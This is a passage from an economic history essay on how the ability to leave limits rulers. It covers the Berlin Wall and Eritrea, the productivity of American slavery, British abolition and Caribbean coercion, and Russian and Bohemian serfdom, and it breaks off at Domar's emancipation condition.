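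The rebels avoided villages where soldiers were staying and used informants to find out who had anything worth stealing, which suggests their motive was theft rather than revenge. Taxes, which state officers now collected informally, fell from about $17,900 a year per village to $10,600, but villagers were in much more danger. This is one military operation in one area, but it isolates the effect of a shorter time horizon unusually well.

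### Leaving as a check on rulers

Even a ruler with a long horizon takes 80% from people who are trapped, so how much a ruler takes depends heavily on whether people can leave. Charles Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956) imagined towns that compete for residents by offering different mixes of taxes and services. A town that charges too much for too little loses its residents. Tiebout assumed that people knew every town's terms and lived on dividends, so they would not lose a job by moving. Moving is much harder for a peasant whose only wealth is a field. Economists have nevertheless applied this logic to many kinds of ruler, and *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) extends it to superintelligent AI.

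Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) points out that unhappy people can also protest or organise, which he calls voice, but that people who leave are no longer there to do it. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (2006) treats this as a bargaining problem in which a ruler and his citizens divide a benefit worth 1. If the citizens leave, they get *q* and the ruler gets *r*, which add up to less than 1.

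- Unorganised citizens get *q*, which is just enough to stop them leaving.
- Organised citizens also get half of what both sides save by avoiding a departure, which brings their share to (1 + *q* − *r*)/2.
- Organising is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than (1 − *q* − *r*)/2.

Suppose *r* is 0.2 and *q*, the value to citizens of leaving, is 0.4. Citizens then get 0.4 if they are unorganised and 0.6 if they are organised, so they organise only if it costs less than 0.2. If the ruler closes the border and *q* falls to 0, they get nothing if unorganised and 0.4 if organised, so they organise if it costs less than 0.4. Closing the border therefore lets the ruler offer much less but makes a revolt more likely. Gehlbach concludes that rulers always want to make organising harder, but may or may not want to stop people leaving. Rulers who do stop people leaving will probably need more police.

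### Did Europe's divisions protect people?

After the fall of Rome, no ruler united Europe again. Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that the resulting competition among its states made modern economic growth possible. Joel Mokyr's *A Culture of Growth* (2016) makes a related argument about ideas. A king could ban a book, but its author could often cross a border and find a printer, and perhaps a patron, since rulers competed for famous scholars. Scholars also wrote to one another across borders, so an idea that survived in one country could spread to the rest.

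Skilled workers also benefited sometimes. In 1685 Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in France. Within weeks, Frederick William of Brandenburg-Prussia offered French Protestants, known as Huguenots, tax exemptions and freedom of worship, and about 20,000 came. Erik Hornung (2014) found that, a century later, Prussian textile workshops were more productive in towns where more Huguenots had settled.

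Louis forbade ordinary Protestants to leave and sent men to the galleys if his guards caught them trying, but he ordered their pastors to leave within two weeks. This makes sense in Gehlbach's model, because the pastors could organise people, while ordinary Protestants such as the weavers produced revenue.

It is much less clear that Europe's divisions protected most Europeans. Prussia welcomed foreign weavers while its laws bound many of its own peasants to the land as serfs. Olson warns that dispersed power can produce many small autocracies, each with a captive population. Rivalry also led to wars and to taxes to pay for them. Eighteenth-century Britain took a far larger share of its people's income in tax than the unified Chinese empire did, and the Thirty Years' War killed a large part of the population of the German lands.

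China's period of fragmentation is perhaps the hardest case for the argument. Before 221 BCE, several Chinese states fought one another for more than two centuries. Scholars moved from court to court looking for patrons, and Chinese philosophy flourished, much as Mokyr's argument would suggest. But the winner was Qin, which registered its households and punished people for their neighbours' crimes. Competition among the states had given scholars other courts to flee to, but it also produced a winner that removed this option by conquering its rivals.

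### The Berlin Wall

According to German History in Documents and Images, about 2.7 million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and August 1961, including some 330,000 in 1953. Around half were under 25. West Germany treated them as citizens and they spoke the language, so leaving was easier for them than for most emigrants.

The East German government occasionally tried to keep people by treating them better. In 1953, faced with strikes, it withdrew an increase in work quotas. But in 1960 it pushed most of the remaining private farmers into collective farms, and about 200,000 people left that year. On 13 August 1961 it closed the border in Berlin. Later in the 1960s the number leaving fell below 20,000 a year.

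The government then asked more of people. Factories joined a campaign whose aim, according to Neuer Weg (1980), a journal of the ruling party, was to raise productivity faster than wages. *Unruhe im eingeschlossenen Land* (Münkel 2011) describes an army recruitment drive that began three days after the border closed and put heavy pressure on students to "volunteer". Conscription followed in January 1962. The Stasi, the secret police, also grew, which fits the expectation that a ruler who stops people from leaving will need more police.

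Last's *Farming Behind the Wall* describes how the Berlin Wall changed the villages around Erfurt. Before it was built, a farmer who hated the collective could still go west. Afterwards, the state could send farmers to labour camps for refusing collective work, and a court sentenced one man to four and a half years' hard labour for neglecting cows. When officials found another farmer's hidden potatoes, he told them to take them all and give him a train ticket to Bonn, the West German capital.

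Even so, the state could not take everything. Half of the fully collectivised farms in the district needed subsidies to pay their members the minimum for 1961. At least 162 members tried to resign within about a month that winter, mostly over pay. Living standards rose over the following decades. The party needed people's work and remembered the uprising of 1953, so it was still under some pressure to treat them tolerably after the Wall went up.

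The Wall lasted 28 years. East Germans could leave in large numbers again in 1989 because Hungary opened its border with the West and the Soviet Union made clear that it would not send troops to save its allies. Tens of thousands left, and many of those who stayed protested. Competition with West Germany had drawn people away throughout, but it could not bring down the East German state while the border was closed and the Soviet Union was willing to protect it.

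Eritrea still has a similar policy. Its citizens need an exit visa, which the government seldom grants to people of national service age. Service officially lasts 18 months but can continue for years, and it often consists of building or farm work rather than soldiering. More than half a million Eritreans have fled anyway. The government demands 2% of the income of Eritreans abroad and may refuse consular services to those who don't pay. So a ruler can benefit from restricting exit even if some people escape, and can sometimes continue to tax those who do.

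To leave, people also need a place that will take them. Prussia wanted weavers and West Germany wanted workers, but many countries now turn away poor migrants they don't expect to gain from. Competition for people therefore rewards good treatment only where people can move and are worth attracting. Most of the people East Germany allowed to leave after 1961 were pensioners. They no longer worked, and the state saved a pension each time one left, so they could not have won better treatment by threatening to go.

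## Did slavery end because it could not compete?

Slave owners in the Americas controlled people more completely than East Germany did, since they could also sell them. If powers that mistreat people lose, slavery should have been among the first systems to go, and it did disappear within about a century. Slaves in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, freed themselves in the 1790s. Britain ended slavery in its Caribbean colonies in the 1830s, the United States in 1865 and Brazil in 1888. But if free labour had been beating slavery, planters' profits and the price of slaves should have been falling before abolition and crops should have been moving to farms that paid wages, whereas the opposite was happening in the United States.

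### How productive were the plantations?

For a long time many historians held that American slavery was unprofitable and that planters kept it going for the sake of their social position. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman attacked this view in *Time on the Cross* (1974). They concluded that buying a slave usually paid as well as the best investments in manufacturing, and that southern agriculture in 1860 was 35% more efficient than northern agriculture. The second figure compares an index of output per unit of input,

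*A* = *Q* / (*L*⁰·⁵⁸ *T*⁰·²⁵ *K*⁰·¹⁷)

where *Q* is the value of what farms produced, *L*, *T* and *K* are labour, land and capital, and the exponents are the shares of farm income that went to each. Southern farms without slaves scored 9% above northern farms, and farms with slaves scored 40% above them. Within the South, slave farms were therefore about 28% more efficient than free ones (1.40/1.09).

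Fogel and Engerman credited this advantage to gang labour. On larger plantations, planters split the field hands into teams that depended on one another. At planting time one team opened holes, the next dropped the seed and a third covered it, so each team had to keep up with the one in front. Fogel later estimated that a hand in a gang produced in about 35 minutes what other farmers, slave or free, produced in an hour. This is much the same advantage, measured as work per hour. Someone who does 1.7 times as much work per hour raises output by a factor of 1.7⁰·⁵⁸ ≈ 1.36, but the index still counts one worker. So plantations may have got more labour out of each person without using that labour more efficiently. The index picks up anything that the list of inputs leaves out, and Evsey Domar, who formulated this version of it, was wary enough to call it the "Residual", as The New York Review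 of Books pointed out in a critique of the book.

Gavin Wright objected that the census covered the crop of 1859, when demand for cotton was high and good weather had made yields per acre abnormally large. Because the index values crops at market prices, it includes the effects of the good harvest and British mills' demand in its measure of slavery's productivity. Wright also argued that small free farmers grew their own food before they risked land on cotton, while large plantations could plant more of whatever sold best. Demand for cotton grew much more slowly after 1860, so the boom would have faded even without a war.

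In *One Kind of Freedom* (1977), Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimated that once owners could no longer force them to work, freed people worked between 28% and 37% fewer hours per head than they had as slaves, partly because many women and children left the fields. Estimates that draw on their work put the fall in the slave states' farm output between 1860 and 1880 at 33%, which Ransom and Sutch blamed more on the loss of this labour than on damage from the Civil War. They also estimated that slaves had received about half of what they produced, whereas Fogel and Engerman had put the share at 90%.

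Fogel and Engerman's efficiency figure has held up better than their claim that planters achieved it more through rewards than whipping. Their evidence on whipping came from a single plantation, where they counted 0.7 whippings per hand per year. Herbert Gutman rechecked the same records, found mistakes in the count and calculated that the owner had somebody whipped every 4.56 days on average. But in a 1995 survey cited in Thomas Weiss's review of the debate for the Economic History Association, only 28% of economists and 35% of historians rejected the claim that slave agriculture was efficient compared with free agriculture. A defender of the weak version of the hopeful claim can still point to what planters spent on overseers and patrols, but can hardly maintain that American slaves produced less than free farmers.

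### Why did cotton picking get faster?

The plantations also became more productive over time. *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2008) collected the records of 142 plantations, with about 700,000 daily entries for 6,200 slaves. The average amount of cotton each slave picked per day quadrupled between 1801 and 1862, although they still picked it all by hand.

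Edward Baptist's *The Half Has Never Been Told* (2014) attributes the rise in cotton picked per person to torture. In Baptist's account, overseers weighed each person's cotton every evening, whipped those who had missed their quota and raised the quotas of those who had met theirs, so people had to keep finding faster ways to pick. Olmstead and Rhode attribute most of the rise to new varieties that planters bred, many of them from Mexican cotton, with larger bolls that were easier to pluck. They quote an earlier estimate that typical daily picking rose from 50 or 60 pounds to between 125 and 150 after a variety called Petit Gulf arrived in the late 1820s.

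Baptist defended the argument in *Correcting an Incorrect “Corrective”* (2015), a post on The Junto, a blog about early American history. Baptist conceded that better seeds were part of the reason enslaved people picked faster, but argued that survivors had described torture as the method that made them do so, and that economists should not dismiss their accounts. In *Cotton, slavery, and the new history of capitalism* (2018), Olmstead and Rhode accused Baptist and two other historians of mishandling the evidence. They also showed that the amount picked rose and fell with the ripeness of the crop over each season, which does not look like people meeting a quota.

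Improved seeds explain the growth better than whipping does. Planters were already using the whip in 1801, so Baptist would have to show that they used it far more, or far more effectively, in each later decade. But better seeds only raised how much a person could pick, and planters still used force to keep people picking until dark and to keep the extra cotton for themselves.

Both sides of the dispute accept the fourfold rise, which is what mainly matters here. Coercion did not stop the plantations from innovating, since the people who bred the cotton were not the people working in the fields. Britain tried hard to grow comparable cotton elsewhere in its empire and failed. From 1800 to 1860, American cotton output grew by 6.6% a year while the real price of cotton fell and the real price of slaves kept rising.

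### Owners' profits and the wider economy

The price of an average slave rose from $377 in 1850 to $778 in 1860, so buyers evidently expected slavery to last and remain profitable. But an owner can profit even when the harm to the worker exceeds the value of what the work produces, as in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. A society built around slavery may also deter anyone who is free to live elsewhere.

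Bleakley and Rhode (2024), in *The Economic Effects of American Slavery*, looked for this second effect along the border between the slave and free states, which followed the Ohio River for much of its length. Soil, climate and access to markets were similar on both sides. A landowner on the slave side could do everything a neighbour across the river could, and could also use slaves, so his land should have been worth at least as much. Bleakley and Rhode used the 1860 census to compare counties within 300 miles of the border.

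| | Slave side compared with free side |
|---|---|
| Value of farms per acre | about 55% lower |
| Rural population | about 50% lower |
| Wages of free workers | about 10% higher |
| Farm productivity (within 150 miles) | 2–5% lower, not statistically significant |

The gap in farm values remained when Bleakley and Rhode controlled for soil, rivers and old glaciers, and it mostly vanished when they drew an imaginary border 50 miles north or south of the real one. Since productivity was almost the same, they conclude that free people were giving up cheaper land and better wages to avoid living in a slave state. Free people had reasons to avoid slave states, where poor white men had to spend nights patrolling for runaways, there were half as many schools in a given area, and planters ran the state governments. By 1860 nearly a quarter of the male household heads born in the South were living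 in the North. The states south of the Mason–Dixon line, the southern border of Pennsylvania, had held half of the American population in 1790. In 1860 the slave states held 38%, according to a 2025 talk by Bleakley and Rhode. So the South was losing the competition for free settlers even though it was outselling its rivals in cotton.

But the border region grew very little cotton, and slavery was most profitable further south. Francis (2025), in *Did Slavery Impede the Growth of American Capitalism?*, followed farm values across the whole country after abolition. If slavery had held southern values down, they should have recovered, but by 1870 farm values in the former slave counties had fallen by about 54% relative to those in the free ones. The loss was temporary in counties where few people had been slaves. Where half the people had been slaves, it was still around 45% in 1900, too long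 after the war to be explained by destroyed fences and livestock. Francis also tried to reproduce Bleakley and Rhode's finding that the gap in rural population went back to 1790, but found a significant gap only from 1840.

These results can be reconciled because the price of a farm measures what it is worth to its owner. Slave laws kept free settlers away, which made land cheap. But planters with many slaves had so much unpaid work done on each acre that their land was worth more with slavery than without it. When the slaves became free, part of that value went to them instead of to the planters.

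### What was emancipation worth?

Hornbeck and Logan (2025), in *One Giant Leap*, tried to estimate the economic gain from freeing enslaved people. An employer must pay free workers at least what the work costs them, or they will refuse it. An enslaver pays only *r*, which covers upkeep and the return on the price of the slave, while the slave bears a cost *c*. Freeing one person therefore adds *c* − *r* to the economy. They set *r* at $60 a year, half of it upkeep, and a free farm worker's income at $40 per member of the household.

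Nobody can observe *c* directly. The lowest estimate uses the wages that planters offered after the war to people who would keep working in gangs. These wages were about 2.5 times the normal rate, but few people accepted them. A middle estimate adds payment for all the other hours of a slave's life. The highest uses the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from the extra pay that people demand for dangerous jobs. If that value is 150 times an annual income of $40, then at 7% interest the estimate is 150 × $40 × 0.07 = $420 a year.

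| Basis for the cost of enslavement | *c* | *c* − *r* | Gain for 4 million people | Share of US GDP in 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra pay for gang labour | $100 | $40 | $0.16 billion | 4% |
| The same, plus all other hours | $180 | $120 | $0.48 billion | 12% |
| Value of a statistical life | $420 | $360 | $1.44 billion | 35% |

The range is wide because the estimate in the bottom row treats a year of slavery as nearly as great a loss as a year of being dead. A 2023 draft by Hornbeck and Logan gave only the 35% figure and called it a rise in productivity. In *What Does Hornbeck & Logan's $1.44 Billion "Aggregate Economic Gain" from Emancipation Really Mean?*, DeLong (2023) thought they had proved their case but found it unclear what the number measured. The people who gained were very poor and freedom was unusually precious to them, while those who lost were rich ex-slaveholders, so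 the dollar total probably understates how much better off people were.

Almost none of the gain from emancipation was money. In Hornbeck and Logan's figures, the value of what a person produces on the farm falls from $60 to $40 after emancipation. A government cannot tax people's relief at no longer being whipped, or buy rifles with it. So emancipation could make a country much better off but, for a time, somewhat weaker against rival powers.

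Over a longer period, ending slavery may also have raised output. In a model by Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025), freed workers can move. Farm productivity still falls, but many people leave for the North and for jobs in manufacturing and services, and GDP rises by 9.1%. The welfare of the enslaved rises by about 1,200%, while that of free workers falls by 0.7%. The actual migration was slow, and roughly nine in ten black Americans still lived in the South in 1910. American slavery probably raised output in the short run and reduced it in the long run, so a rival would have benefited only if it could wait for the long-run loss.

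### Slave wealth and British industry

Britain was at war with France for much of the eighteenth century and could not let itself fall behind. Scholars have long disputed whether slavery made it stronger, and Heblich, Redding and Voth brought new data to the question in *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution*. When Parliament abolished slavery, it paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, and the officials who handled the claims recorded the owners' identities. The three economists used these records to map slaveholding wealth across Britain.

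Rich industrial towns might have attracted slave owners, so finding slave wealth and industry in the same places does not show which came first. Heblich and his co-authors used the weather to get around this problem. When bad winds lengthened an Atlantic crossing, more of the captives on board died, and the slave traders lost money. Places whose traders had met bad winds ended up with less slave wealth, for reasons unrelated to the places themselves. Places with more slave wealth had fewer people working in farming, more in manufacturing, and more cotton mills. Heblich and his co-authors estimate that slave wealth raised national income by about a decade's worth of growth, and local income by over 40% in the places most involved.

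Growth was slow in that period, so a decade of it amounts to a few per cent of income. The national figure also comes from a model and depends on what the investors would otherwise have done with their money. Sceptics have long thought the trade too small to matter much. David Eltis and Stanley Engerman (2000) calculated that slave ships made up less than 3% of British shipping by tonnage, and that many other industries were about as large as sugar. Portuguese and Brazilian ships carried more captives than British ones over the whole history of the trade, and neither country industrialised early. Slavery was not enough to make a power strong, but there is no sign that it made Britain weaker, and it probably helped a little.

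### Was British slavery in decline?

Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery once it no longer paid. He held that the sugar colonies had become steadily less important to British capitalism since American independence, and that industrialists saw no reason to keep protecting expensive colonial sugar. If Williams was right, abolition is fairly good evidence that slavery was losing out to economic competition.

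Drescher (1977) argued the reverse in *Econocide*, using trade statistics that Williams had also relied on. British trade with the West Indies rose sharply between the early 1780s and the end of the century. Its share of all British overseas trade peaked in the early 1800s and began its long decline only well after 1807, when Parliament banned the slave trade and cut the planters off from new captives. The title refers to Drescher's view that Britain damaged its own economy because the public had turned against the slave trade.

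David Ryden replied in *Does Decline Make Sense?* (2001) that sugar planters were in an economic crisis by 1807, and that the crisis was critical to the timing of the slave trade's abolition that year. He may well be right, but this does not support Williams's argument. The planters were short of money because they had grown too much sugar, not because free farmers had undercut them. The glut also gave other planters a reason to let Parliament stop the supply of new slaves. Williams's argument is stronger for the abolition of slavery itself in 1833, because the colonies had lost importance by then. But they had lost it after Parliament stopped the trade, so ending the trade may have partly caused the decline.

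Sugar grown by free and enslaved workers eventually competed on similar terms. From 1846 Parliament phased out the tariffs that had kept foreign sugar out of Britain, and slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil came in. Jamaica's sugar output had already fallen by about half since emancipation, while Cuba's rose more than fourfold between 1840 and 1870. Cuba also had fresher soil and newer mills, so slavery doesn't explain all of its growth, but there was little sign in the sugar market of 1850 that free labour was winning.

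### Making rivals give it up

Abolitionists faced the problem from the start that if Britain stopped trading in slaves and others carried on, the others would take over the business. Slave ships carried about two million more people across the Atlantic after 1820. Britain therefore set out to end the trade for everybody. It paid Spain £400,000 and Portugal £300,000 for treaties restricting their slave trades, and kept a naval squadron off West Africa that seized about 1,600 ships. Martinez's *Slave Trade on Trial* stresses the role of treaties and courts, some of them international, in ending a trade that was still enormously profitable. Britain used force where persuasion failed. In 1850 its warships attacked slave ships inside Brazilian harbours, and the Brazilian trade ended within a few years.

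Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* estimates that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it. Much of the expense came from higher sugar prices and lost trade, which are harder to measure than naval spending because nobody knows how much trade Britain would otherwise have done. But it would be strange for a power to bear even a fraction of this expense if abolition served its commercial interests. Kaufmann and Pape attribute Britain's persistence mainly to religious Dissenters, who often held the balance between evenly matched parties in Parliament. A study by Gwee and Tan of votes on whether to end the patrols, reported in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), also found that principle explained support for the patrols more than economic interest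 did.

Britain could do this because it had the strongest navy in the world, and some of the wealth that paid for that navy came from slavery. A weaker country with the same convictions would have given up its own trade, and others would have taken it over. Britain's rule spread across the Atlantic because Britain was strong, but the content of that rule came from British politics.

### Haiti and the American Civil War

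The defenders of slavery also lost two wars. Saint-Domingue was the richest colony in the Caribbean when its roughly half a million slaves rose in August 1791. They and the armies that grew out of the rising fought off Spanish and British invasions. In 1802 Napoleon sent an army to retake control, with a view to restoring slavery, but the rebels and yellow fever destroyed most of it. Haiti declared independence in 1804.

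Haiti's was the only slave revolt to found a lasting state, and the new rulers were under heavy pressure to coerce people themselves. Toussaint Louverture, a former slave, used soldiers to keep field workers on the plantations because he needed sugar and coffee to pay for guns. In 1825 France sent warships and made Haiti promise 150 million francs to compensate the former owners. Meanwhile, planters in Cuba and Brazil had bought more slaves and taken over Haiti's markets. Slavery had ended in one of the most profitable colonies, but it was still spreading elsewhere.

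The Civil War is the best evidence for the view that slavery ended because it could not compete. National Review has described the war as a test of each system's capacity to produce, which the free system won. The eleven Confederate states had about 9 million people, 3.5 million of them slaves, against some 22 million in the rest of the country. The North also had most of the railways, nearly all the navy and about nine tenths of manufacturing. The Confederacy still held out for four years, partly because of slavery. Slaves grew its food, dug its trenches and worked in its ironworks, so it could put more than three quarters of its white men of military age into uniform.

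Slaves began escaping to the Union army soon after the Civil War started. In May 1861 three men who had been building a Confederate gun battery in Virginia escaped to Fort Monroe, and the Union general there, Benjamin Butler, refused to return them. About half a million people reached Union lines during the war. Some 180,000 black soldiers served in the Union army, most of them from slave states, and Lincoln said in 1864 that the Union could not go on without them. The Confederacy lost a worker and the Union gained a soldier each time a man escaped and enlisted. Slaves can fight hard for their owners, as the slave soldiers of several Muslim states did, but the Confederate Congress agreed to recruit slaves only in March 1865, a few weeks before the surrender.

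Slavery weakened the Confederacy in the Civil War, but only because an enemy army was close by and offered freedom to enslaved people. The Union fought at first to keep the country together, with four slave states on its side, and turned to emancipation later, partly because it needed the men.

It is harder to judge how much of the North's advantage in numbers came from slavery. If Bleakley and Rhode are right, part of it did, because settlers had been avoiding the slave states for decades. But the North also had more coal and an earlier start in industry, and a slave power with twice its enemy's population might well have won. The war also does not show that slavery was about to collapse by itself. Slaves were more expensive in 1860 than ever before, and the southern states seceded because they had lost an election. If they had stayed in the Union, they would probably have kept slavery for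 decades longer.

### The sugar islands after 1838

In the British Caribbean, emancipation left the planters in charge of local government. A compulsory "apprenticeship" replaced slavery in 1834, and full freedom came in 1838. Many freed people then wanted to farm their own plots, often on land they had no title to. This was bad for the plantations, because anyone with a plot could turn down a low wage.

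Dippel, Greif and Trefler (2020), in *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, studied 14 of these colonies from 1838 to 1913. They describe planters lobbying governments to evict and imprison squatters, which made life outside the plantation worse. Where it became easier for smallholders to avoid plantation work, for reasons outside the planters' control, the planters lost power, the prison population shrank and farm wages rose, even though fewer people worked for wages on farms. Less coercion of smallholders accounted statistically for most of the rise in wages. Coercion through the police and the courts therefore helped keep pay low on the sugar islands for decades after slavery.

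The availability of land made a large difference. In Barbados, planters owned almost all the usable land, so most freed people had to go on working for them. Trinidad and British Guiana had plenty of empty land, and planters there brought in workers from India instead. More than 400,000 Indians came to the British Caribbean between 1838 and 1917 on contracts that usually lasted five years, and a magistrate could send them to prison for missing work. The system was still running in 1917, when the British government of India stopped recruitment under pressure from Indian nationalists.

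## Did serfdom weaken states, and did rivals force them to end it?

In the eighteenth century Prussia, Austria and Russia all depended on serfs, and they had rivals whose peasants were free. These states fought in the wars that decided which European powers rose and fell, while Caribbean planters lived an ocean away from them. If mistreating peasants made states lose, the effect should be easiest to see in their history.

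A serf was a peasant who could not legally leave a lord's estate without the lord's permission. Serfs usually fed their families from plots of their own, but they had to work on the lord's land or pay him dues. In Russia, where a law code of 1649 made leaving a crime, lords could also sell, lease and punish their serfs, so serfdom there often differed little from slavery.

### The puzzle of the Black Death

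The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people between 1346 and 1353, and labour became scarce almost everywhere. By 1500 serfdom had declined in most of western Europe. But over the next few centuries, lords east of the river Elbe took away peasants' right to move and demanded more work from them, a change historians call the second serfdom.

Michael Postan, and later Douglass North and Robert Thomas, explained why peasants in the west became freer. After the plague, peasants could choose among empty farms and town workshops, so a lord who would not lower his demands lost his tenants. This account is called neo-Malthusian because it treats population as the main cause. By this account, Polish and Bohemian serfs should have become freer too, but they did not.

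Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, started from Russia and came to nearly the opposite view. Where good land is plentiful, peasants can farm for themselves, so an employer has to pay them almost everything they produce, and nothing is left to support a lord. Any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can exist together, but never all three. A government that wants a landowning class therefore has to stop peasants from moving. Domar admitted that this did little to explain the West after the plague, because the outcome depended on what governments did, and he had no theory of that.

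Robert Brenner rejected both accounts in *Agrarian Class Structure and Economic Development in Pre-Industrial Europe* (1976). The same loss of population was followed by freedom in some places and serfdom in others, so population could not explain the difference. Brenner thought the relative strength of lords and peasants decided the outcome. Villages in western Germany had long run their own affairs and were used to resisting lords together, while villages in the colonised lands further east had less experience of this. His argument explains the outcome only if historians can measure a village's strength independently of whether it won.

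Countries differ in so many ways that comparing them can hardly settle the argument. *Was Domar Right?* (Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards, 2021) instead compares villages within Bohemia, where all lords operated under the same state. It uses a 1757 tax register that recorded the land, households and forced labour of 11,336 villages. The average village had 13 households and owed its lord 27 days of human labour a week, or about two days per household.

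The three economists used land per household a century earlier, which they had for 5,199 villages, to reduce the risk that some hidden feature of a village had affected both its land and its labour dues. They found that 10% more land per household raised forced human labour by up to 4%. When they also counted the work of draft animals, the increase was over 5% in nearly 95% of the villages. They suggest lords could more easily check whether a team of oxen had turned up.

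Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, ran a similar test in Estonia using plague itself. The epidemic of 1710–12 killed about 57% of the population, but it emptied some manors and spared others nearby, and Raster could not explain the difference by their soil, roads or density. Where population loss was one standard deviation larger, serfs' contracts required about 8% more work per unit of land in 1732. The figure rises to 20%, though with a wide margin of error, when Raster uses recorded deaths to isolate the effect of the plague.

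So Domar was right about how hard lords pressed their serfs once the state had given them the power. Neither test explains why lords had that power in the East and lost it in the West. Towns were probably part of the reason. Only 3–4% of Bohemians lived in towns of more than 5,000 people, against 17–19% of western Europeans. An earlier version of the Bohemian study, also called *Was Domar Right?* (Klein and Ogilvie 2017), found some evidence that weak towns had left serfs with few alternatives. In Estonia, lords controlled access to the towns and sent runaways back. Acemoglu and Wolitzky add that population loss in eastern Europe probably raised the price of grain more than it raised what a runaway could earn.

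Lords also had to stop competing with one another for peasants, since each could gain by luring away a neighbour's. Domar suggests that English lords failed to unite because the plague had hit their estates unequally. Those who had lost the most tenants were glad to take in runaways. English governments capped wages and restricted movement, with little lasting effect. The Bohemian crown helped its lords more by banning them from competing for serfs and making them return fugitives.

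### How war helped to create Russian serfdom

The rulers of Muscovy, the state that became Russia, took the landowners' side because they needed soldiers. Domar, drawing on the historian Vasily Kliuchevsky, points out that Muscovy spent 50 of the 103 years from 1492 to 1595 at war with Poland-Lithuania or Sweden, and also fought the Crimean Tatars almost continuously. It could not pay a large army out of taxes, so it supported its soldiers with grants of land, which were worth little to them without peasants to work it.

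From 1552 Russia conquered the Volga region, which had better soil, and peasants left the centre of the country to settle there. Great nobles could keep their workers by offering protection and privileges, but ordinary fighting men could not, so they pressed the government to stop peasants from moving. Russian peasants were free in 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. Competition between states therefore helped create serfdom in Russia, because the quickest way for a poor state to support more soldiers was to give them peasants' labour.

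Serfdom continued to supply men and money after Russia had replaced this army with a conscript one. Peter the Great introduced regular levies of recruits in 1705 and later a tax on every male peasant. Lords chose which of their serfs to send and were responsible for the tax, so the state needed few officials of its own. The Habsburg rulers of Bohemia also relied on lords, setting the number of recruits and amount of tax due from each estate and leaving its lord to deliver them. They had some reason to restrain lords, who were taking money and labour that the state wanted, but Klein and colleagues note that when serfs rebelled, the crown sent troops to help the lords.

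Sweden, which had never allowed serfdom at home, ruled Estonia in the seventeenth century. Its government was appalled by the serfdom there and planned to abolish it, but the plan lapsed when Peter's army conquered Estonia in 1710, and the serfs were not freed for another century. According to Raster, serfdom became harsher under Russian rule. Russia's victory does not show that serfdom made it fight better, because it had several times as many people as Sweden, but a state with free peasants did lose a province to one with serfs.

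Russia's victory over Napoleon is an even clearer case. In June 1812 Napoleon invaded with about half a million men. He faced an army of mostly conscripted peasants, many of them serfs, who had to serve for 25 years. Conscription freed a serf from his lord, but so few men came home that families mourned recruits as if they had died. Hunger, disease, cold and Russian attacks destroyed most of the invading army. The tsar raised more recruits and, with his allies, entered Paris in March 1814.

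Slaves helped to defeat the Confederacy because the Union army offered them freedom. Napoleon could have made Russia's serfs the same offer, but he never did, partly because he hoped to make peace with the tsar. A state with serfs was less vulnerable when its enemies also feared a peasant revolt.

The Russian system had one military disadvantage that grew with time. Serfs who became soldiers were freed, so the state could not train large numbers of them for a few years and send them home as a reserve without freeing much of the peasantry. Instead, it had to feed and pay a huge army in peacetime, and it had few trained men to call on when a war went badly.

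### What Russia gained by freeing the serfs

Serfdom also harmed the economy. *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (Markevich and Zhuravskaya, 2018) measures the harm by comparing provinces before and after the emancipation of 1861. Private serfs made up 43% of the rural population of European Russia, but their share ranged from 0.1% in Arkhangelsk, in the far north, to 83% in Mogilev, now in Belarus. Most other peasants lived on state land and faced more predictable dues. If serfdom had held farming back, provinces with many serfs should have started to catch up after 1861.

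Places with more serfs did grow faster after emancipation, and there was no sign of this beforehand. But lords might still have owned more serfs in places that were about to grow for other reasons. To address this, Markevich and Zhuravskaya also used Catherine the Great's confiscation of church estates, most of it in 1764. Nobles seldom received this land afterwards, so the peasants on it were less likely to be private serfs a century later, for reasons unrelated to the economy of the 1860s.

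*This land is my land* (2018), the American Economic Association's summary, lists gains from abolition of about 16% in farm output, 37% in industrial output and 17.7% in GDP. It also lists a gain in height. People born into former serf families after emancipation were 0.78 centimetres taller as adults than they would otherwise have been, presumably because they and their mothers ate better. The industrial figure is the least certain because it rests on only eight years of data, and estimates in a 2017 draft ranged from a 39% increase to a threefold one, depending on the method.

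Markevich and Zhuravskaya think serfs deliberately grew less grain than they could, because a lord who saw a bigger harvest might raise their dues the next year. The law of 1861 fixed the dues, so peasants kept whatever extra they produced. This would explain why three quarters of the gain came within ten years, too soon for new machines or better schools to have done much. It also fits the draft's finding that harvests clearly improved only in provinces where few lords seem to have kept dues steady before 1861.

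The land reform that followed cancelled almost half of the gain. Former serfs had to buy their land through the village commune, usually with a state loan that they repaid over 49 years. Many communes periodically redistributed plots, so a family that improved a field could lose it to a neighbour. Markevich and Zhuravskaya separated this effect from that of personal freedom by using the fact that landlords with large debts delayed the sale. This method works only if landlords' debts were unrelated to how farming was going to develop, which is plausible but impossible to prove.

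After emancipation, farm output fell in the American South but rose in Russia. Differences in supervision probably explain much of the contrast. An overseer could watch a gang of slaves all day, but Russian serfs did much of their farming on their own plots, where the lord could not easily tell bad luck from idleness.

In the draft, Markevich and Zhuravskaya estimate that Russia would have been about 50% richer in 1913 if it had freed the serfs in 1820. The estimate assumes that Russia could have grown from 1820 as fast as it did in the railway age, or as fast as east European countries that had freed their serfs earlier. But even the immediate gain of about 18% would have mattered to a state competing with Britain and France. In the late eighteenth century Russia was one of the world's largest iron producers, with serfs working in the Urals, but by 1860 Britain made more than ten times as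 much iron as Russia did.

### Why owners did not free their serfs themselves

A lord gained from emancipation only if the extra output was worth more to him than the wages he would have to start paying. Domar wrote the condition as

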